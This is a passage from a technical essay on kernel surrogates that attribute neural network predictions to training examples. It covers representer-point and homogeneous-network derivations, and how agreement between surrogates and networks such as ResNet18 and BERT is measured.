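The kernel is the last-layer kernel, and the sum is exact. The layers below can have any form, and the stationary point doesn't have to be a global minimum. With cross-entropy, each training image has a positive weight for its own class and negative weights for all the others, and the weights are larger in magnitude when the network is less certain of the label. For a given class, Yeh and colleagues call images with positive weights excitatory and images with negative weights inhibitory. When one network misclassified an antelope as a deer, they found that many of the most inhibitory training images showed an antelope next to another animal and were labeled as the other animal.

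If the last layer has a bias that the penalty doesn't cover, the sum gives each logit minus its bias. The stationarity condition for the bias is Σᵢ ℓ′_{i,c} = 0, so the weights for each class sum to zero.

Stochastic gradient descent rarely stops at a precise stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues continue training the last layer alone with a more exact optimiser, which takes little compute. If the network was trained without weight decay, they refit the last layer with the weight-decay penalty to reproduce the network's own probabilities. This took under a minute for VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. The correlation between the original and reconstructed probabilities was almost 1 on both training and test images. However, this is weaker evidence of a close match than it seems, because most of the probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and two models that agreed only on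 the easy images would also correlate strongly.

The refit also changes what the weights mean. The derivative is now the refitted probability minus the original one, so a training image gets a large weight if the penalty has pulled the refit away from the network on that image, and the image's true label has no direct effect on its weight.

In a test on telling cars from horses, Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the training labels, ranked the examples by the size of their weights and corrected the labels in that order. They found as many wrong labels as influence functions did, and the retrained models were more accurate. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, says the method is more numerically stable than influence functions but depends only on the final layer's representation. The sum divides only v_c among the examples, although training also produces the activations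 h(x).

### Homogeneous networks with weight decay

For some networks the same argument works for all the layers at once. A network is homogeneous of degree L if multiplying every parameter by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L:

f(x; cθ) = c^L f(x; θ)

Fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU activations have this property if they have no biases, and L is then the number of layers. Doubling every weight in a three-layer network of this kind multiplies its output by eight. Differentiating both sides with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

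∇f(x; θ)·θ = L f(x; θ)

The offset is therefore (1 − L) f(x; θ), a known multiple of the output. Now suppose that training minimises the summed loss plus (λ/2)‖θ‖². At a stationary point

Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ) + λθ = 0

so θ = −(1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ). Substituting this into Euler's identity gives

f(x) = −(1/(λL)) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

where K is the after kernel. There is no bias and no initial function, and the weight on example i is its loss derivative times a constant. (If the loss is an average over N examples, the constant is 1/(λLN).)

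The network f(x) = abx has degree 2 in its weights. In this example, a = b, the loss is half the squared error, λ = 0.5, and the two training points are input 1 with target 1 and input 2 with target 1.5. Setting the derivative of the regularized loss with respect to a to zero and dividing by a gives (ab − 1) + 2(2ab − 1.5) + 0.5 = 0, so ab = 0.7. The loss derivatives at the two points are 0.7 − 1 = −0.3 and 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1. The kernel is (a² + b²)xx′ = 1.4xx′, and 1/(λL) is 1. At x = 1, the first point contributes 0.3 × 1.4 = 0.42 and the second contributes 0.1 × 2.8 = 0.28. These sum to 0.70, the network's output at x = 1.

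When the loss is half the squared error, the weights αᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/(λL) also solve the linear system (K + λL·I)α = y, where K is the kernel matrix on the training inputs. The network therefore computes the same function as kernel ridge regression with the network's own final kernel.

The contributions can be unreasonable even when their sum is exact. With λ = 0.01 in the same example, ab rises only to 0.798, but the contributions at x = 1 become 16.1 and −15.3. The formula divides each point's error by λ, and these errors don't shrink with λ because no line through the origin fits both points. In a network flexible enough to fit all its training data, the errors shrink along with λ and the contributions stay moderate.

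An appendix of *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) derives the result from the training dynamics. Under gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) and weight decay, the output obeys

df(x)/dt = −Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ K(x, xᵢ) − λL f(x)

and when the output stops changing, the two terms balance. Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, prove it for infinitely wide networks that learn features. The algebra itself doesn't depend on width. They use the infinite-width limit to calculate the final kernel without training a network.

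Lauditi and colleagues also compared the formula with a real two-layer network with 5,000 hidden units, trained on 300 images from two CIFAR-10 classes. The kernel formula matched the network's test outputs well when they trained it with weight decay, which makes the effect of the initial parameters fade exponentially. Without weight decay it did not match, because the initial parameters kept affecting the function. This test covered one small network under nearly ideal conditions. They note that regression on the final kernel often approximates trained networks well in other settings too, and that nobody has a complete theory of when or why.

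For several classes the exact sum uses the whole table of inner products:

f_c(x) = −(1/(λL)) Σᵢ Σ_{c′} ℓ′_{i,c′} K_{cc′}(x, xᵢ)

The trace kernel discards the off-diagonal entries, and Engel and colleagues also normalise it, so this result would not make their surrogate exact even for a classifier that met every condition.

### Without weight decay: the maximum margin

Classifiers trained on cross-entropy without weight decay have no stationary point to reach, because once every training example is correct, larger parameters always lower the loss. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied the direction in which the parameters grow. For a homogeneous network that classifies all its training data correctly with a small enough loss, they proved that any limit of the direction θ/‖θ‖ satisfies the first-order optimality conditions, known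 as the KKT conditions, of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every i

with labels yᵢ of 1 or −1. The proof covers gradient flow, and also gradient descent if the network is smooth, which excludes ReLU. According to the KKT conditions there are multipliers μᵢ ≥ 0 such that θ = Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢ ∇f(xᵢ; θ), and μᵢ is zero unless yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) is exactly 1. Euler's identity then gives

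f(x) = (1/L) Σᵢ μᵢ yᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

This is a support vector machine with the limiting network's tangent kernel. Only the training examples on the margin, the ones closest to the decision boundary as measured by the network's output, get any weight. A short list of examples would then explain a prediction completely, whereas Engel and colleagues found contributions spread over thousands of images.

The sum describes the limiting network, rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1. It explains the predicted class and the relative sizes of the outputs, but the logits of a real checkpoint have a different scale. Real checkpoints may also be far from the limit. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs at a constant learning rate, and the margin, adjusted for the size of the parameters, was still slowly increasing. It grew much faster when they raised the learning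 rate as the loss fell, which took the loss below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

There is indirect evidence that ordinary training gets close enough for the weighted sum of gradients to carry real information. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) searches for inputs and coefficients whose weighted gradients add up to a network's parameters, and recovers recognisable training images. In *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023), Buzaglo, Haim and colleagues extended the method to several classes. From a network trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images, they recovered 101 good copies with ten classes and 40 with two. They suggest that a classifier with more classes has more examples on the margin. They also point out that weight decay makes the parameters a weighted sum of training gradients for any loss, even if the network is not homogeneous. Without homogeneity, though, this doesn't determine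 the offset, so it isn't enough to derive the output.

Whether the sum is exact also depends on the optimiser. Euler's identity involves θ, and the KKT conditions for the Euclidean norm make θ a sum of gradients, which gives the kernel form. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) states the conditions for a general norm, where the sum of gradients equals a (sub)gradient of half the squared norm. That (sub)gradient generally isn't θ, so the sum of kernel values no longer gives the output. *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) studies a family of training rules that generalise gradient flow. It recovers the support vector machine with the tangent kernel in some cases, but finds that in general no inner-product kernel can express the limit.

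### Networks that break the conditions

Homogeneity is the first assumption to fail. *Classifying Overlapping Gaussian Mixtures in High Dimensions* (2024) states that ReLU networks are homogeneous if they have no skip connections (which add a layer's input to its output) and no biases beyond the first layer. A skip connection adds terms of different degrees, so the network has no single degree L.

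Biases are a smaller problem. For f(x) = abx + d, Euler's identity becomes ∇f·θ = 2f − d, which leaves a remainder of d/2. If weight decay covers d too, stationarity gives d = −(1/λ) Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ, so the remainder can also be divided among the training examples. If d is exempt from weight decay, as biases often are, the remainder can't be attributed to any example.

Normalisation layers make a stationary point impossible when the network is trained with weight decay. Batch normalisation rescales the outputs of the layer before it to a standard size, so multiplying that layer's weights w by a positive constant doesn't change the loss. The gradient of the loss is therefore perpendicular to w. The gradient of the weight decay term is parallel to w, so the two can cancel only if w is zero. The usual ResNet18 has skip connections and batch normalisation. BERT has skip connections, layer normalisation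 and an activation function that isn't homogeneous.

If training of a homogeneous network stops early, when the total gradient r = Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) + λθ isn't quite zero, the sum over training examples differs from the network's output by ∇f(x)·r/(λL). A small λ magnifies this error. In the example with λ = 0.01, stopping at ab = 0.788 instead of 0.798 makes the sum at x = 1 equal to 4.7, six times the network's output.

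Engel and colleagues trained their BERT models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's gradient, so the weight decay balances the rescaled gradient. A sum that used this balance would need an inner product with the same rescaling, which is a different kernel. So for both of their main types of network, a surrogate has to get its weights another way.

### The axioms and three ways to get weights

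Tsai and colleagues approach the weights from the opposite direction, by asking which scores would be acceptable as explanations. Let φ(xᵢ → x) be the score of training example i for the prediction on x. Besides efficiency, which requires the scores to add up to the output, they propose five axioms:

- Continuity: a tiny change to x makes only a tiny change to the score.
- Self-explanation: an example that has no effect on its own prediction has no effect on any other.
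- Symmetric zero: if two examples each affect their own predictions, and the first has no effect on the second, then the second has no effect on the first.
- Symmetric cycle: for any loop of examples, such as A to B to C and back to A, the product of the scores is the same in both directions.
- Irreducibility: the table of scores among any set of training examples has a determinant of at least zero.

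Their theorem is that scores satisfy these five axioms, for every training set, exactly when φ(xᵢ → x) = αᵢ K(xᵢ, x) for some weights αᵢ and some continuous positive-definite kernel K. Much of this restriction comes from the cycle axiom. Scores of this form satisfy it because K is symmetric, so both directions around a loop multiply the same weights and the same kernel values.

Read literally, the irreducibility axiom is too strict for the theorem. For a single example, the determinant is αᵢ K(xᵢ, xᵢ), so a negative weight violates the axiom. But the theorem allows any real weights, and every method here produces negative ones. The axioms justify separating a weight from a similarity, but they give no reason to prefer sums that equal the output. Influence functions, for example, have the same form, with a kernel that includes the inverse Hessian, but their scores needn't add up to the prediction.

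Given a kernel, Tsai and colleagues obtain weights in three ways. Projection fits a kernel machine to the network's outputs with a penalty λ, and the weight on example i is −1/(Nλ) times the loss derivative at the fitted machine's output. The second method uses the loss derivative at the network's own output, −ℓ′ᵢ, without fitting a kernel machine. They justify it as an approximation to projection. For a homogeneous network at a stationary point with weight decay, the kernel sum with these weights equals the network's output apart from the constant factor 1/(λL). Tracking adds up −ℓ′ᵢ times the learning rate, divided by the batch size, over every training step that used the example. These are the weights that gradient descent would give a kernel machine with a constant kernel.

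For the tangent kernel, their projection fits the parameters θₛ in the surrogate f(x; θ*) + ∇f(x; θ*)·(θₛ − θ*). Without the penalty, θₛ = θ* reproduces the network exactly, and the training examples play no part. With the penalty, θₛ is a weighted sum of training gradients, and the kernel sum equals ∇f(x; θ*)·θₛ. The surrogate's output is that sum plus the offset f(x; θ*) − ∇f(x; θ*)·θ*.

Their experiment measured how well the scores identify training examples that lower a prediction. For each test input, they removed the training examples with the most negative scores, in steps of 2% up to 10% of the training set, and retrained. They then averaged the rise in the network's score for that input. The image tasks were telling 1s from 5s in the MNIST handwritten digits and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 5,000 to 6,000 training images per class. The networks had three layers and about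 95,000 parameters. Each figure is an average over 50 networks, with ten test images per network, and higher is better. The ± values are 95% confidence intervals.

| Weights | Kernel | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | After kernel | 1.88 ± 0.25 | 2.27 ± 0.18 |
| Loss derivative | After kernel | 2.41 ± 0.30 | 2.81 ± 0.20 |
| Tracking | After kernel | 3.52 ± 0.48 | 3.26 ± 0.19 |
| Tracking | Tangent kernel at initialisation | 3.18 ± 0.46 | 1.35 ± 0.20 |
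| Tracking | Last-layer kernel | 3.44 ± 0.46 | 2.26 ± 0.13 |
| Projection | Last-layer kernel (Representer Point Selection) | 2.51 | 1.65 |
| Random removal | – | −0.50 ± 0.16 | 0.14 ± 0.10 |

Tracking gave the best weights on both tasks. Tsai and colleagues suggest that loss derivatives carry little information once training has converged, while tracking also counts the earlier steps. On MNIST, the intervals for the three kernels with tracking overlap, so the results don't show which is best. On CIFAR-10, the after kernel is clearly better than the initial and last-layer kernels. It also did better than both on two text tasks. With tracking, it scored 2.08 on spotting toxic comments and 2.56 on telling world news from sports, against 1.34 and 2.14 for the last-layer kernel.

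Projection performs worst, even though it is the only one of the three that is meant to reproduce the network's outputs. This can happen because the experiment measures the effects of removing examples, and a sum can match an output without predicting those effects. The figures cover only small two-class networks and the removal of examples with negative scores.

### Weights that the kernel leaves undetermined

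The kernel and the surrogate's outputs do not always determine the weights. For example, if two training examples have identical inputs and their weights sum to 1, weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give the same surrogate as weights of 10 and −9. But the first choice makes the examples look equally important, while the second makes them seem to have large, opposing effects.

Tsai and colleagues prove that adding any vector v in the null space of the kernel matrix K (Kv = 0) to the weights leaves the surrogate unchanged on every input, including new ones. This is because vᵀKv is the squared length of Σᵢ vᵢ ∇f(xᵢ). When Kv = 0, the weighted gradients therefore sum to zero, and the inner product of that sum with any other gradient is also zero.

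The null space can also be non-trivial when all the inputs differ. In the example f(x) = abx with λ = 0.5, the kernel matrix has rows (1.4, 2.8) and (2.8, 5.6), and v = (2, −1) is in its null space. The exact formula gave weights of 0.3 and 0.1. Subtracting 0.1 × v gives weights of 0.1 and 0.2, and the contributions at x = 1 change from 0.42 and 0.28 to 0.14 and 0.56. The sum is still 0.70, but the second training point now appears to matter four times as much as the first, instead of two-thirds as much.

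Tsai and colleagues choose by convention to use the loss derivatives, which are unique because they depend only on the surrogate's outputs. This gives weights of 0.3 and 0.1 here. Fitting the weights directly by gradient descent from zero gives 0.1 and 0.2 for the same function, because every step adds a combination of rows of the kernel matrix and so never moves the weights along the null space. If the fit starts elsewhere, any null-space component of the starting weights remains unless a penalty on the weights removes it.

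Engel and colleagues' projected pseudo kernel has far fewer features than CIFAR-10 has training images, so its null space has at least 39,760 dimensions for each class. The contributions of individual images therefore depend partly on how the fit was initialised and regularised, and the difference cannot be detected by comparing outputs.

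## Testing whether the surrogate behaves like the network

Comparing a surrogate's outputs with the network's can show whether the surrogate is a suitable model of the network, but not how it should divide a prediction into contributions, because many sets of weights give the same outputs. If the two give different outputs on new inputs, the contributions explain the surrogate rather than the network. Engel and colleagues therefore test agreement before they interpret any contributions, and how well their surrogates do depends a good deal on what counts as agreement.

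### Why equal accuracy is weak evidence

The early tests compared accuracy. Long took the tangent kernel of a network after different amounts of training and used it in a hard-margin support vector machine, which separates the training classes by the widest possible gap. He chose this machine partly because of the maximum-margin results for networks trained to convergence. For a long stretch of training, the machine's test error was much lower than the network's, so the kernel evidently held a lot of what the network had learned. But the machine must have classified some images correctly that the network got wrong, so it can't have been computing the same function.

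Even equal accuracy would not show that the surrogate and the network are the same function. The ResNet18 that Engel and colleagues explain classifies 93.07% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and its trace-kernel surrogate scores 0.28 points lower, so the two models make 693 and 721 errors. With this accuracy difference, they may differ on as few as 28 images if the surrogate repeats all of the network's errors, or on 1,414, about a seventh of the test set, if they share no errors.

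*Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* compares two kernel machines that use the after kernel, one fitted to the network's own training images and the other to the same number of images the network had never seen. Both had nearly the same test error as the network across a range of dataset sizes. Similar accuracy is therefore not enough to validate an attribution, because the second machine would attribute its predictions entirely to images that had no part in training the network.

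### Measuring agreement input by input

The ideal surrogate, as Engel and colleagues define it, gives the same class probabilities as the network on every input. They settle for a weaker requirement, that the two models rank inputs similarly. For each test input they take the probability that each model assigns to the correct class, which gives two lists of numbers, and compute Kendall's tau between the lists. Two inputs form a concordant pair if both models give the higher probability to the same one, and a discordant pair otherwise. Then

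τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs)

Tau is 1 if the models order every pair the same way, −1 if they order every pair in opposite ways, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The share of pairs that the models order the same way is (1 + τ)/2, so a tau of 0.8 means they agree on 90% of pairs.

Suppose a problem has two classes and the models give these probabilities to the correct class of five test images:

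| Test image | Network | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

The models order eight of the ten pairs of images the same way and two differently (images 1 and 2, and images 4 and 5), so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

Engel and colleagues report two other measures. The accuracy difference is the surrogate's test accuracy minus the network's, which in the example is 60% − 80%, or −20 percentage points. The rate of shared misclassifications is the number of inputs on which both models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number on which at least one is wrong. In the example, both give the same wrong answer on image 5 and only the surrogate is wrong on image 4, so the rate is 0.5. A rate of 1 means the two models make the same mistakes.

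The additional measures are needed because tau depends only on how the probabilities are ordered. If the network gives three images probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, tau is 1, but in a two-class problem the surrogate misclassifies all three. Engel and colleagues argue that when tau is 1, some invertible function turns the surrogate's probabilities into the network's. They fit such functions, a straight line or one of two S-shaped curves, on half of the test set and check them on the other half. They leave out probabilities so close to 1 that converting them back to logits caused numerical errors.

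If this function is linear, so that the network's logit is a fixed multiple of the surrogate's logit plus a constant, multiplying every contribution by that multiple and adding the constant gives the network's logit. If the function is curved, no single rescaling works for every input. Comparing probabilities can also miss a difference in the logits, because softmax depends only on the gaps between them. A surrogate with logits 1 and −2 gives the same probabilities as a network with logits 5 and 2, but the contributions to its first logit add up to 1, while the network's first logit is 5.

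### What two unrelated classifiers would score

A tau of 0.7 is hard to interpret until we know what two unrelated models would score. Engel and colleagues work this out with a thought experiment involving two equally common classes, labelled 0 and 1, and two models whose outputs are close to the label on nearly every input. Each model adds small, independent random noise to its outputs, so both models are accurate but otherwise unrelated.

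Now pick two inputs at random. Half the time they belong to different classes, and both models give the higher output to the input from class 1, so the pair is concordant. The other half of the time they belong to the same class, and only noise decides which output is higher. The two models then agree as often as they disagree, and these pairs cancel out:

τ = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line, does far worse as a test. Plotting one model's outputs against the other's gives a tight cluster at (0, 0) and another at (1, 1), and any two clusters lie on a line. The covariance between the models is the variance of the label, which is 1/4, and each model's own variance is 1/4 + σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. So

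r = (1/4) / (1/4 + σ²)

With σ = 0.1, Pearson's correlation is 0.96. Spearman's correlation, which applies Pearson's formula to the ranks of the outputs, is 0.75 by a similar calculation. Two models that share only the right answers therefore look almost identical by Pearson's correlation, but only moderately related by Spearman's. Engel and colleagues give this as their reason for abandoning Pearson's correlation, which Yeh and colleagues had used.

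The calculation extends to models that make mistakes. If their accuracies are p and q and their errors fall independently, then

τ = ½ (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

and Pearson's correlation, when the noise is small, is twice as large. At 95% accuracy for both models, tau is about 0.41 and Pearson's correlation 0.81. Engel and colleagues also simulated the opposite case, a second model that copies the first and adds noise of the same size as the first model's own. Tau was 0.75 there. On this scale, then, 0.5 means no connection beyond the labels and 0.75 means a noisy copy.

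All of this assumes that the score is the probability of a fixed class, so the outputs cluster near 0 for one class and near 1 for the other. If the score is instead the probability of the *correct* class, an accurate model gives nearly every input a value close to 1, whatever its label. The outputs then form one large cluster, the order of almost every pair depends on noise, and both tau and Pearson's correlation are close to 0 for unrelated models.

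Engel and colleagues define their measure using the correct class, which would make the baseline 0. But their two-class image networks have a single output, which they read as the probability of class 1, and they also use class 1 when they map a surrogate onto a two-class network. The baseline of about 0.5 may therefore apply to their two-class scores, but it doesn't apply to their ten-class scores.

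### Scores on ordinary test data

Engel and colleagues fitted trace-kernel surrogates to eight kinds of network. For the two-class image problems, they used the first two classes of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and trained 100 networks per problem from different random seeds. The fully connected network had four layers, and the convolutional one had twelve. Another group had trained the three large CIFAR-10 networks. The last column of the table shows what the formula gives for unrelated models with the same accuracies. This baseline uses class 1 for the two-class image problems and the correct class for the ten-class ones. BERT has two outputs and either convention is possible, so its baseline is a range.

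| Network | Data | Networks | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy difference | Tau | Tau if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | MNIST, two classes | 100 | 99.64 | +0.03 | 0.708 | 0.49 |
| Convolutional | MNIST, two classes | 100 | 98.4 | −0.2 | 0.857 | 0.47 |
| Convolutional | CIFAR-10, two classes | 100 | 94.94 | −2.1 | 0.711 | 0.39 |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 100 | 97.95 | −2.2 | 0.882 | 0.44 |
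| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.07 | −0.28 | 0.776 | 0 |
| ResNet34 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.33 | −0.29 | 0.786 | 0 |
| MobileNetV2 | CIFAR-10 | 1 | 93.91 | −0.4 | 0.700 | 0 |
| BERT | CoLA | 4 | 83.4 | −0.1 | 0.78 | 0 to 0.22 |

Tau ranges from 0.700 for MobileNetV2, a compact convolutional network, to 0.882 for the Fashion-MNIST networks. Engel and colleagues cite the minimum of 0.7 as evidence of high agreement throughout. Every score is well above its baseline, so the surrogates agree with their networks more than the labels alone would explain, but the scores aren't equally impressive.

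The fully connected MNIST networks are the least convincing case. Their test set had 980 images of each class, and both models order almost every pair of images from different classes correctly, so τ ≈ ½ + ½(2s − 1) = s, where s is the share of same-class pairs that the two models order alike. A tau of 0.708 therefore means that the surrogate and the network agree on the order of about 71% of same-class pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The two-class CIFAR-10 networks have practically the same tau, but both models make more errors there, which lowers the chance baseline for tau from 0.5 to 0.39. The same score is therefore better evidence for CIFAR-10, even though the accuracy gap between the surrogate and the network is much larger.

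For the ten-class networks, a baseline of 0 is too low. Two networks trained separately on CIFAR-10 would probably both be less sure of a blurred bird than of a sharp one, so their tau would be positive even though neither imitates the other. A fairer baseline would be the tau between two networks that differ only in their random seed, which the thought experiment doesn't provide. So I don't think we can tell how much of the 0.776 for ResNet18 is specific to this network and how much any good classifier would share.

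The ResNet18 classifies both images correctly in about 87% of all pairs of test images. Tau therefore depends mostly on whether the surrogate ranks, for example, an image with a probability of 0.9999 above one with 0.999, a difference that affects no decision. A surrogate that made exactly the network's mistakes but ordered the images at random within the correct group and within the misclassified group would have a tau of only about 0.13. A high tau is therefore strong evidence that the surrogate ranks easy images as the network does, but rather weak evidence that the two make the same mistakes.

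### Two rankings of the same kernels

Engel and colleagues compared six kernels on ResNet18 and BERT, and the choice of measure changes which one looks best.

| Kernel | ResNet18: tau | ResNet18: accuracy difference | ResNet18: shared errors | BERT: tau | BERT: accuracy difference | BERT: shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0.776 | −0.30 | 0.75 | 0.809 | +0.1 | 0.67 |
| Trace, not normalised | 0.658 | −0.52 | 0.65 | 0.5 | +0.6 | 0.71 |
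| Projected trace | 0.737 | −0.20 | 0.77 | 0.800 | +0.1 | 0.61 |
| Projected pseudo | 0.407 | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.72 | +0.5 | 0.86 |
| Embedding | 0.768 | −0.32 | 0.80 | 0.65 | −0.3 | 0.86 |
| Last-layer | 0.630 | −0.20 | 0.73 | 0.52 | −0.1 | 0.91 |

Differences in accuracy barely distinguish the surrogates. On ResNet18, the trace kernel and the projected pseudo kernel are both 0.30 points less accurate than the network, but their tau values are 0.776 and 0.407, respectively.

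By tau, the trace kernel is best on both networks, and Engel and colleagues recommend it as the most consistent. Its lead over the embedding kernel on ResNet18 is only 0.008, which comes from one network and so has no error estimate. On BERT, the lead is 0.16, several times the standard errors. Normalising the kernel helps on both. (For BERT's trace kernel the paper gives a tau of 0.78 in one table and 0.809 in another. The gap is not much larger than the standard errors of 0.02 and 0.009, and it is small compared with the differences between most kernels.)

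For BERT, ranking the kernels by shared errors largely reverses their ranking by tau. The last-layer kernel has the highest shared-error rate, 0.91, but the second-lowest tau, 0.52, while the trace kernel and its projected version have the highest taus and the lowest rates. Chance can't explain any of these rates, since two unrelated models that are each wrong on a sixth of the sentences would have a rate of about 0.09.

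With two classes, two models that are both wrong on a sentence must give the same answer, so we can convert the rate into how often they disagree. The network is wrong on 16.6% of the test sentences, and each surrogate is wrong on about as many. The trace-kernel surrogate's rate of 0.67 therefore implies that it and the network give different answers on about 6.5% of sentences. For the last-layer surrogate, the figure is about 1.6%. So on BERT, the last-layer kernel matches the network's answers best by a wide margin, despite having nearly the worst tau.

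The last layer could account for both results. BERT's logits are linear in the final activations, so a linear classifier on those activations can easily find nearly the same boundary between the classes. But neural collapse would leave the last-layer kernel with little information for ranking sentences within a class, and tau mostly measures that ranking. This is my interpretation, which no one has tested here. Engel and colleagues acknowledge that the shared-error rate "clouds" the choice of the best kernel and call for a better measure than tau.

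The right measure depends on the explanation one wants. Explaining why BERT rejected a sentence requires a surrogate that also rejects it, so the shared-error rate is more relevant. Explaining why the network is more confident about one sentence than another requires a surrogate that ranks them in the same order, which tau measures. Good agreement across the test set doesn't guarantee agreement on a particular input, so it is worth checking that the two models agree on that input before reading its contributions.

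### Fitting to the network's outputs instead of the labels

For most kernels, surrogates fitted to the true labels matched the network more closely than surrogates fitted to its outputs, and the difference was large for the trace kernel. On ResNet18, the trace kernel's tau fell from 0.776 with the true labels to 0.442 with the network's outputs, and its accuracy gap grew from 0.30 to 0.66 points. On BERT, its tau fell from 0.809 to 0.50, while tau for the other five kernels fell by between 0.14 and 0.3.

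ResNet18 had exceptions. The projected pseudo kernel improved from 0.407 to 0.671, the best of the kernels fitted this way, and the last-layer kernel stayed at 0.63. Engel and colleagues conjecture that a surrogate does better when it solves the same optimisation problem as the network, but this doesn't explain why the projected pseudo kernel improved so much.

There is another reason to doubt that the targets alone caused the drop. The BERT models classify more than 99% of their training sentences correctly, so if the targets were the models' probabilities, most targets must have been close to the labels and should have given nearly the same fit. Something else may have differed, such as the loss or how far the optimiser got, and the comparison can't separate these possibilities. I would treat the result as a warning about the fitting procedure, not as evidence that imitating a network is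 a bad way to build a surrogate.

### Surrogates that are more accurate than the network

A surrogate fitted to labels may predict better than the network, in which case it no longer reproduces the network's behavior. In *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024) trained 100 small networks to approximate each of three smooth functions of one variable from about 200 sample points. The networks had three hidden layers of 128 units with tanh activations. They extracted the tangent kernel and the last-layer kernel from each trained network and fitted a kernel regression with each to the same points. The regressions had clearly lower test errors than the networks for all three functions, and the two kernels did about equally well. The same happened when they trained 100 networks to separate two classes of points in the plane.

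If a network has a linear last layer, the surrogate must fit the training labels at least as well as the network does. The network's output is a weighted combination of its last-layer features, which are among the features of the tangent kernel, and the kernel regression picks the combination of kernel features that best fits the labels. If the network's optimiser stopped short of the best fit, the surrogate fits the labels better than the network does. Qadeer and colleagues see this as a way to improve a network with little computation by retraining its last layer.

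When the surrogate is more accurate than the network, it is less useful for explaining the network. If the network's typical error is 0.10 and the surrogate's is 0.01, the two functions must differ by at least 0.09. The surrogate lacks nearly all of the network's error, so dividing the surrogate's output among training examples cannot account for that error, which is often what people want explained.

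The effect depends on the network and on the stage of training. When Qadeer and colleagues replaced tanh with ReLU, the gap disappeared, and in the regression problems the tangent kernel did slightly worse than the network. They attribute this to overfitting with discontinuous features. They also trained a small convolutional network 33 times on two classes of Fashion-MNIST and of CIFAR-10, and the tangent kernel's classifier came close to the network's final accuracy well before the network did. Long's results are similar. A label-fitted surrogate of a half-trained network shows what the network's features could achieve, which may be quite different from what the network does with them. Engel and colleagues' ResNet18 and BERT models were fully trained, and none of their surrogates was more than 0.6 points more accurate than its network, so this problem is small in those two comparisons.

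A surrogate can also get a high agreement score while missing something important about the network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to regression networks and measured agreement with R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the surrogate reproduces. Some surrogates with high R² lost the network's accuracy gains over simpler models, and several predicted the data less well than a linear model trained on it directly. This can happen because a network may differ from a linear model in only a small part of its output, which has little effect on an average score. Eshbaugh didn't study kernel surrogates, but tau is also an average, so it could have the same problem.

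### Small changes to the input

Every score so far comes from a finite test set. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, distinguishes agreement on a finite set of points from functional equivalence, where the surrogate and the model give the same output on every input in the domain. Engel and colleagues' ideal is functional equivalence, but their tests measure only agreement on a finite set. One way to check inputs between the test points is to search near a test image for an input on which the surrogate and the network disagree.

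Engel and colleagues compared networks with their surrogates using adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to cause an error. They trained networks with three layers of 100 units to tell 1s from 7s in MNIST, then fitted a support vector machine using each network's tangent kernel. To attack a model, they changed the pixels in seven steps, each in the direction that raised the model's loss, while keeping every pixel within a fixed distance of its original value. They tested each network and support vector machine on images made to fool the model itself, its counterpart, and independently trained models.

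The support vector machines were much more vulnerable to attack than the networks they came from. In several kinds of attack, the errors of the two models rose at different rates as the permitted change grew. Some images close to an ordinary digit therefore change the surrogate's answer but not the network's. The surrogate's contributions depend on the image through the kernel values, so they can change sharply under an alteration that barely changes the network's output.

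The experiment is small and used support vector machines instead of the softmax surrogates from the main tests, though Engel and colleagues believe the limitation applies to both. They also let pixels leave the valid range during the attack, so some of the altered images couldn't be real inputs.

In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) found a closer match between kernel and network, in a setting where one was more likely. They trained wide two-layer networks with small learning rates, which kept the networks close to the infinite-width theory, and compared them with the exact infinite-width kernel. The loss gradients of the network and the kernel machine with respect to the input pixels stayed strongly aligned throughout training. Attacks calculated from the kernel, without access to the trained weights, lowered the networks'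 accuracy about as much as attacks calculated from the networks themselves.

Engel and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence against the infinite-width kernel as a surrogate, because the alignment declines during training. The two readings are compatible, since the alignment can decline and still be high. The settings also test different things. Attacks that transfer from a kernel machine to a network show that the two share weak points, but the kernel machine may have many others that the network lacks. Networks that barely leave the kernel regime should resemble a kernel machine, but most networks that people want to explain have left that regime.

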